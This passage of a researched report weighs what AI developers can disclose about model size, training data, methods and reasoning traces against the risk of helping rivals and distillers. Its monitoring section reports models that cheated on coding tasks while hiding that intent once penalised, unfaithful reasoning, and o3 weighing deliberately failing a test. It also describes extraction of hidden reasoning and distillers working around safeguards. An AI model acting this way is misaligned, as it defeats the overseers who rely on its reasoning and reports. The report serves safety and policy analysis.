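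Finding the widths of two old OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048) cost a dollar or two each, and finding those of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiments, confirmed that all the widths were correct but asked the team not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo. The request had little effect, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

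That is also the width of the smallest model in the first LLaMA family, which Meta had made public a year earlier. It is hard to see how a competitor would have used this secret. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer, although they thought it might help with future attacks. This gives some support to Google's concern about security, but little to its concern about competitors.

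OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Most providers now go further and show a score only for the token the model picks. As a result, some customers lost useful features, including ways to keep a model's output to a required format. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that some information still gets through. On 32 open-weight models, treated as though they were closed, they estimated width with an average error of 23%. For models above three billion parameters, they estimated depth and size to within about 53%, partly from response times. But the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost about $2 million at $10 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o given in The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large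 anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

### Developers who publish the architecture

A rival that just wants a working design can skip much of this effort. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and inspect its layers. Li's study includes Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, so a company planning a very large mixture-of-experts model in 2026 can start from a complete example.

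A closed developer could answer that its models are better and that the best design may not be among the public ones. Li's estimates put several closed models above the largest open-weight one. DeepSeek's openness also doesn't prove that a closed developer could safely publish the same details, since a company that releases a model has already revealed far more than its parameter count.

Musk's announcement is better evidence, because xAI volunteered the size of a model it hadn't finished training. He evidently thought the number was more useful as advertising than as a secret. But 6 trillion parameters is an impressive number to advertise, and a developer that had matched its rivals with a model a tenth of the size would have more reason to keep the size secret.

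### What safety readers learn from size and compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, and puts extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI lists 33 models above this threshold and 22 more that are probably below it but that it cannot confidently rule out. Without published compute figures, the public can't tell whether those 22 models are exempt from the duties or their developers are ignoring them. The regulator is better informed because developers must notify it when a model crosses the threshold.

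Compute is a much weaker guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 is one reason for doubt, and the rapid growth of training compute is another. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold. With such growth, a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. Direct tests of whether a model can help make a weapon are better evidence of that ability than compute, though high compute is a reason to insist on the tests.

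Size matters more to people comparing methods. Nikolić notes that without knowing a model's size, nobody can tell whether it did better because of a cleverer algorithm, better data or more parameters. Safety researchers also need to know the size to predict whether a worrying behaviour will get worse in larger models.

Readers can estimate energy use from hardware figures. If the leaked account of GPT-4 is right, 25,000 chips drawing up to 400 watts each would have used up to 23 gigawatt-hours in 95 days, excluding cooling. A developer could publish the energy total instead of the chip count, but a rival could use that total to make a rough estimate of compute.

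### The four questions

| | What a rival can do with it | Other routes to it | How long it stays valuable | What a safety reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Estimate running costs | Price, speed and factual knowledge, to within about a factor of three | Until developers change how they trade size against data | Fair comparisons between models |
| Architecture type | Choose a design that has worked at scale | Leaks, new staff, open-weight models | Months, in GPT-4's case | Usually little |
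| Hardware | Plan a similar run and estimate its compute | Company statements, leaks | Roughly one generation of chips | An estimate of energy use |
| Exact training compute | Judge the developer's efficiency | Benchmark scores, to within about a factor of two | As long as the developer's method stays ahead | Whether a legal threshold applies |

A parameter count can quickly lose its value to competitors. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI estimated that by late 2024 leading models were nearly an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4, although it called its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain". A rival that copied GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters in 2023 would have built a model that was expensive to run just as the leaders were moving to cheaper ones.

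Exact training compute is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because it can expose an efficiency advantage that outside estimates miss. But safety readers rarely need the exact figure. Suppose a developer with a model of 10¹¹ active parameters says only that training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The public then knows that the EU threshold applies. A rival can estimate only that the model was trained on 17 trillion to 170 trillion tokens, a range too wide to show whether the developer is unusually efficient.

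## Training data and training methods, including safety training

Anyone can download much of the public web, but choosing from it, cleaning it and adding to it takes skill, so training data can't be sharply separated from training methods. Sutskever had a point when he said that "training data is technology", but that doesn't mean every fact about the data is worth hiding. For example, a competitor that learned only that a model was trained on 17 trillion tokens would still have to decide which tokens to use.

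### How much detail a rival needs

Developers can describe their data in a few words or in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.

| What the developer publishes | Example | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of source | Web pages, books, user conversations | Nothing new |
| Named sources | A particular publisher's archive | Download or license it, if the owner agrees |
| Mixture proportions | 60% filtered web pages | Copy them, if its own sources are similar |
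| Filtering rules | Keep the tenth of pages that a classifier scores highest | Copy them |
| Synthetic-data pipeline | The prompts, the model that answers them and the checks on its answers | Rebuild it, given a capable model |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | A broken program, with tests that show whether the model has repaired it | Train on them, if the developer releases the environments themselves |

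Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's training data sources as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic data. Other large developers use much the same sources, so a rival learns nothing it can act on from the list.

Dataset names are more useful to competitors. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI, which is suing to block a California law on training-data summaries, argued that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and vice versa. The argument is good for a dataset that is for sale and that OpenAI has overlooked, but much weaker for Common Crawl, which everybody has, or for an archive whose owner won't sell to OpenAI.

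Disclosing the proportions of a training data mixture saves a rival some experiments, but the rival can also run those experiments itself with little compute. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues used a model of 280 million parameters to choose the proportions for one of 8 billion. The larger model then needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match one trained on the default mixture.

Once a developer publishes its filtering rules, competitors can easily copy them. *DataComp-LM* (2024) scored web pages with a simple classifier trained to recognise helpful explanations, and kept the top-scoring tenth. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those pages did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across a broad set of tests, with 6.6 times less compute. A company that had found this rule privately would have given up a large advantage by publishing it. But a developer can say that it filters its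 data without revealing the rule, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*.

The same goes for reinforcement-learning environments, which consist of tasks, a setting where the model can act and a program that scores the result. A rival that hears a developer hired lawyers to write tasks can do the same, but it still has to pay for that work unless it gets the finished environments.

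### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted in 2026

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It gives the scale of the data as "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), describes Anthropic's California document as more structured and expects other developers to model theirs on these two.

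In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston objects that Anthropic put the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", which he thinks is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. Anthropic's EU form for Claude Opus 5 supports him, because the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens, which is ten thousand times a billion. Johnston also found no clear mention of the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. In the EU form, Anthropic says that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts".

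The EU forms make comparison easier, since every developer answers the same questions. The table compares Anthropic's form with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, updated its form for Grok 4.6.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
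| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed others | Unnamed | Grok 4.3, and unnamed others |
| More distinctive sources | Office-type work by hired professionals | Physical texts, employees' use of internal models | Posts on X, records of work in the coding tool Cursor |
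| Proportions, filtering rules, environments | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A rival could do very little with any of this. SpaceXAI's mention of Cursor is probably the most useful item, since it suggests that records of programmers at work are worth having. But a competitor cannot simply download Cursor's records or X's archive.

OpenAI and SpaceXAI describe part of their synthetic data in nearly identical words. Both say they use models to add data where "specialized training data is comparatively scarce", and both list the same uses, from instruction following to evaluation. Since the two competitors publish the same description, it contains neither company's secret.

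Some of the answers are hard to believe as they stand. OpenAI says in its California summary that it started collecting data in about 2018, but its EU form gives March 2013 as the start of crawling, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to old pages in archives that somebody else compiled. In July, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed academic repositories and patent databases first among the most relevant websites. Five weeks later, it listed content-sharing services such as X first. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that summaries this general can't be checked by testing the finished model, so outsiders can't tell which answer is better.

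Readers can learn almost nothing from the size bands either. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top band for text as the frontier models. Developers also use the form to report only whether they used a type of source, not how much of it they used.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the EU summaries from A+ to F, first for transparency and then for usefulness. Astra got C+ and D+, Opus 5 got C and D+, and Grok 4.5 got C for both. The highest grades went to small or publicly funded developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Surprisingly, DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and has published detailed accounts of how it trains them, yet it discloses less about its data than the closed American developers do. It may be guarding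 an advantage or avoiding lawsuits, but either way it seems to consider its methods safer to publish than its data.

### How three published methods spread

The first of these methods came from safety research. OpenAI published InstructGPT in March 2022, in a paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues called *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer:

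probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is 135 times as large. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

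OpenAI's InstructGPT paper disclosed a result of great commercial value, and OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT in November 2022. But some rivals hardly needed the paper. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the core idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, released its own detailed RLHF paper less than six weeks after InstructGPT. Meta followed with Llama 2 in July 2023, for which it collected more than a million human comparisons that OpenAI's paper could not have supplied.

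DeepMind published a more general recipe in the same month as InstructGPT. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that into the rule from earlier gives

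compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

With GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the best choice would have been a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, less than a third of the parameters OpenAI used and more than three times the text. DeepMind tested the idea of training a smaller model on more text with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using roughly the same compute.

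A competitor could apply this rule without any of DeepMind's data or code, and the rule applied to its most expensive project, training a large model. In February 2023, eleven months after the paper, Meta released a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. Of the three methods, this is the one whose publication most plausibly hurt its developer.

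Even so, the ratio soon went out of date, when Meta trained its smallest LLaMA model on about 150 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. Publication also exposed a mistake in 2024, when researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed some of the data from a chart in the paper and found that one of DeepMind's three estimates did not fit it.

The third case is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. OpenAI had shown the previous September, with its o1 model, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, but it explained very little about how. DeepSeek explained a good deal. Its model answered each question many times, and a simple program rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, was

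advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, using less than $30 of computing. Full-scale replication was harder. In *DAPO* (March 2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 30 on AIME, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported using the same base model. They reached 50 only after making several changes, which they published. DeepSeek had left out practical details as well as its data. Shen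 and colleagues remark that outsiders still know little about which data made R1 good at mathematics and coding.

So a rival with good engineers needed about two months to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's fairly complete recipe. Some rivals would presumably have developed a similar method without it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published one for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as DeepSeek.

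### What developers think their methods are worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million come down to a few lines of code. Chinchilla makes this believable for training methods, since its main lesson fits on one line and could improve the use of a very large computing budget.

But Amodei was talking about industrial espionage and wanted the American government to help companies defend against it, which gave him a reason to choose a memorable number. A spy who steals the lines of code gets the whole secret, while nobody expects Anthropic to print them in a system card. His remark is a good argument for security and for keeping working code out of public documents, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should explain what behaviour it rewarded in training.

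Google DeepMind's publication policy gives a more useful indication of value. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of research papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months, and that researchers found it much harder to publish. If a six-month delay is enough to make publication acceptable, the company evidently doesn't expect most of these methods to stay valuable for long. In the cost formula, this means it expects A to catch up with T in about half a year.

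In the same report, one employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, GPT-4 in particular. A person close to the company said that it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities. If the employee was right, a review that DeepMind could justify as protecting valuable methods also held back a finding about safety.

### Safety training that also improves the product

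InstructGPT shows why safety training is hard to classify as either safety work or product development. OpenAI's researchers wanted a model that followed people's intentions and did less harm, and the result was also a much better product. Customers dislike chatbots that help someone commit a poisoning or refuse to explain how to kill weeds, so a training method that reduces both problems is commercially valuable.

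Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a short list of written principles, asked it to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the reinforcement learning. This saves a developer much human labelling, some of it unpleasant. Anthropic says it drew the principles partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included specific privacy rules so that Claude would not repeat personal data from its training.

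OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules. OpenAI gives the model the relevant rules, and the model reasons about them before it answers. A second model selects the examples that follow the rules well. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts in those examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI reported that this made its models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

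Both companies also publish the rules that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024 and gave up its copyright in the next major version in February 2025. Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and gave up its copyright in that too. The companies would be unlikely to let rivals copy these documents freely if they thought a rival could take their customers by doing so.

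Publishing the rules for a model's behavior lets customers and journalists see whether a strange answer is a malfunction or what the company intended, and lets critics object to a rule before it causes trouble. The company may also hope that others will adopt its standards, and publishing makes it look responsible. It can get these benefits without publishing the training prompts, the instructions for the model that grades the answers, the number of examples or the stage of training at which it used them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports little about how Anthropic built Opus 5 beyond a broad description of the data, fine-tuning to the constitution and a decision to keep cybersecurity tasks out of training. A rival could quickly copy the constitution, but it would still have to work out how to make a model follow it.

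Suppose a rival does adopt the whole method and its model becomes safer. The developer that published it may lose customers who had chosen it for its reliability. On the other hand, a serious accident with the rival's model could frighten customers away from AI in general, or bring in rules that bind every developer. The publisher gains when such an accident becomes less likely, and publishing pays for itself if

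p × V × (T − A) < reduction in the publisher's own expected losses from rivals' accidents

When a developer publishes its safety training methods, the public gains more than the developer does, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own gains will therefore publish too little about safety training, even if it honestly estimates how much publishing would help its competitors.

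This argument applies less well when the method mainly makes a model more capable. RLHF helped rivals make their models more polite and less harmful, but it also helped them build products that competed with ChatGPT, and it probably sped up the race between developers. A developer can fairly ask whether publishing safety work would also help rivals build products. The Model Spec on its own would not, but deliberative alignment partly would, since the examples and graders would save a rival work.

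### Answers for data and for methods

For data, rivals gain most from filtering rules, synthetic-data pipelines and the names of good sources whose data they could buy. They may learn the names anyway, through leaks or lawsuits. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list in which the contractor Surge AI told workers on Claude's RLHF to use sites such as Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic and to avoid more than 50 others, including Reddit and The New York Times. Lawsuits exposed the collections of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Filters are harder to discover, because a finished model doesn't show which pages its developer threw away. They lose their value once public filters are as good, while an exclusive archive stays valuable for as long as its owner refuses to share it.

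Safety readers mostly need answers to narrower questions about data. Hattingh mentions the risks of test contamination and of someone planting poisoned text in a source. Johnston wants to know whether the data includes material on biological weapons and what the developer did to remove it. A developer could say which dangerous subjects it filtered out, and how much less the model knew about them afterwards, without publishing the filter. Shen and colleagues describe a service that would tell people whether a document was in the training data. A rival with unlimited queries could use it to reconstruct the list of sources, so the developer would have to limit the number of queries.

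A complete training recipe is the most valuable information about methods that a rival could read, and a simple rule like Chinchilla's can be nearly as valuable. But researchers change jobs, and companies often make the same discovery within months of each other, so DeepMind's six-month publication delay is a reasonable guide to how long most methods stay valuable. A method that nobody else finds could stay valuable much longer.

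Readers assessing a model's safety need to know what the developer rewarded, but they can usually do without learning rates and batch sizes. During the reinforcement learning for deliberative alignment, OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the grader to avoid encouraging the model to write deceptive reasoning. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble needs to know that. OpenAI could disclose it in one sentence, which would not be enough for a rival to build a product.

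## Distillation: copying from outputs, and whether documents help

A competitor that can't find out how a developer trained its model can still query the model and train its own on the answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors use it on their models. It doesn't require the developer's documentation, although some documents could make it easier, especially any that contain large amounts of a model's reasoning.

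### From prompts to a trained model

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. The distiller starts by choosing prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as broken programs to repair. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get. Then it throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or too easy. In training, the student predicts each saved answer one token at a time, and the error on each token is

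loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.5, it is 0.69. Training lowers the total loss over all the answers, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The distiller then tests the student on new problems and collects more of the teacher's answers in areas where the student is still weak.

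Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised distillation in 2015. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which contain more information than the answer alone. Outside distillers now get very few of these probabilities and work mostly from text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a student can learn from another model's judgements about which answers are better and why, as well as from its answers.

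### The campaigns reported in 2026

Google and OpenAI both made accusations on 12 February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had caught the campaign in real time, but did not name who was behind it. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that the letter also said Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that generate data, clean it and train on preferences.

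Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, conducted through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported additional, much larger campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main targets |
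|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
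| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding, cleaner training data |

These counts probably overstate how many examples ended up in training. Zhipu used most of one large batch of exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the answers for training.

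Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier suspicion in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic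 data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if America uses them to hold back Chinese AI.

The American government has sided with American AI companies. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo accusing China and others of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that the resulting products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks" for a fraction of the cost. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation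 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

Their advisory is careless in places. It lists the models it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong.

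### How much a student can learn

Research in 2023 suggested that imitation had narrow limits. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned mainly to imitate ChatGPT's style. On tests of facts, coding and problem-solving, they had hardly improved except where the training data closely matched the test. The paper concluded that developers would do better to build a stronger base model.

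Since then, Chinese developers have built much stronger base models, and distillers have been able to train on reasoning as well as finished answers. The reasoning shows the student model how to solve a hard mathematics problem whose finished answer may be just one number. DeepSeek demonstrated the difference this makes with its own models in January 2025. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model gave 47% on AIME, the result DAPO's researchers later tried to match. Training the same base model on about 800,000 examples from R1 instead gave 72.6%.

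A student may need far fewer examples than that. For *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, along with the reasoning of a Gemini model that displayed it at the time. They chose 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved about a quarter of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterward. It solved 16 when trained on all 59,000 examples and 11 when trained on a random 1,000.

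The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a distiller gained. The s1 student model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the researchers wanted one narrow ability with answers that were easy to check. The companies in Anthropic's reports wanted models that can work for hours with many kinds of software, which takes more varied examples. Even so, Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

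Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges in February's two larger campaigns contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The full set of examples for one stage of post-training Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens. Interconnects thinks so much data could meaningfully improve a model, but warns that training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

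### What a document would add

At 500 words a page, the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would contain about 210,000 tokens. The low estimate for February's two larger campaigns is about 700,000 times that many tokens. If a reasoning trace takes 5,000 tokens, a card of that length could hold about 40 traces, and the 1,000 traces that s1 used would fill about 24 such cards.

This comparison suggests that publishing a few transcripts carries little risk, but it doesn't show that releasing thousands in an online appendix would be safe. s1's result suggests that 1,000 well-chosen traces could help a rival with a narrow skill. If researchers chose the hardest and most varied cases for a safety study, they might also be selecting useful training data for the rival.

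A document could also tell a distiller which abilities are worth copying, but developers already advertise these at every launch, and their competitors watch closely. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It presumably needed only the launch announcement to do so, and a less detailed system card would not have hidden the model's existence.

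System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, are even less useful to a distiller because they steer abilities the model already has. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its chat apps since 2024, but copying them does not give a rival Claude's abilities.

Grading rubrics could save a rival more work, because reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model. DeepSeek evidently had rubrics already and wanted Claude's judgement to apply them many thousands of times. A page of criteria in a system card would not replace that judgement, though a large library of rubrics written by specialists might be worth taking.

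Information about safeguards could help a distiller choose which model to copy. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Fable, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought these were less protected. A system card reporting that one model was easier to distil than another might have saved Zhipu some time, but Zhipu found out by trying. Another company that Anthropic caught had run an experiment of over 12,000 requests to see which ones worked. A developer can protect itself by fixing a weakness before it publishes the measurement, and the public still learns that the weakness existed.

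### Who gets to read the reasoning

Competition and safety conflict most clearly over raw chain of thought. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said it would show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but it has since moved to summaries too.

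Developers have a sound competitive reason to hide their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI says these traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and most of the companies in Anthropic's September report went to great trouble to get them. Developers do take steps to hide the traces, but ordinary outputs are hard to call secret because, as the legal research institute LawAI observes, anyone with an account can obtain them.

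Safety reviewers want the reasoning because it sometimes reveals a model's intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of cases with access to the chain of thought and 60% with only the actions and outputs. The reasoning is incomplete, however. In an Anthropic study from the same year, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints it had been given to the answers, its reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

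Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing such thoughts down. A developer whose customers can read the raw reasoning will be tempted to train it to be polite and on-brand, which could make it unreliable as evidence in the same way. OpenAI made a version of this argument for o1. It is a good argument for hiding the reasoning from customers, but not from reviewers.

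A developer can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* examines several incidents that Anthropic disclosed, including a technical error affecting Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, says the failure significantly reduced its confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. It also thanks Anthropic for reporting the problem. Anthropic's disclosure gave distillers nothing to train on.

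Summaries of a model's reasoning serve customers better than reviewers. They let a user follow the main steps, and Anthropic says they make stolen transcripts less useful for training. But a summary may leave out the one sentence in which the model considers deceiving someone, and a reader wouldn't know it was missing. Developers can instead let selected evaluators read the original, as OpenAI did when it gave the research organisation METR access to GPT-5's reasoning. They can also publish short excerpts, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did in September 2025 with passages in which o3 considered deliberately failing a test.

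Distillation defences can also hinder reviewers. Developers look for many similar prompts that target a few valuable abilities and come from accounts that seem to act together. A safety researcher who runs the same test thousands of times produces some of the same signs. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new classifier below 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, but that is an average across all kinds of customers, and the rate for researchers could be much higher. The three security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Unlike a researcher who is blocked, one who receives altered answers may not know it and may publish results that don't apply to the model other people use.

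### What transcripts and reasoning are worth to a rival

Raw reasoning is one of the few things in a system card that a rival can train on directly. A handful of transcripts would teach a model very little. They become useful training data, at least for a narrow skill, somewhere between a few dozen and the 1,000 used to train s1, but nobody has established the threshold.

Rivals have also obtained reasoning by extracting it from the interface, buying logs of other people's conversations and using open-weight models, some of which print their reasoning in full. Extracting it from the interface is getting harder. In OpenAI's own tests, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that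 the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99%, though Anthropic can't count what it fails to detect. In the cost formula, these defences lower A, the time a rival would have saved anyway. When half of all attempts succeeded, a determined rival could already collect what a developer would give away by publishing a thousand traces. Publishing them now would harm the developer more, so the case for withholding raw reasoning in bulk is stronger than it was in 2024.

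A trace's value to a distiller depends on how far ahead the teacher model is. MiniMax's switch within a day suggests how quickly an older model's outputs become less useful than a newer one's. Once open-weight models reason as well as a retired closed model, its developer could release its traces, which would be of little use to a distiller but could still help researchers who study how reasoning goes wrong.

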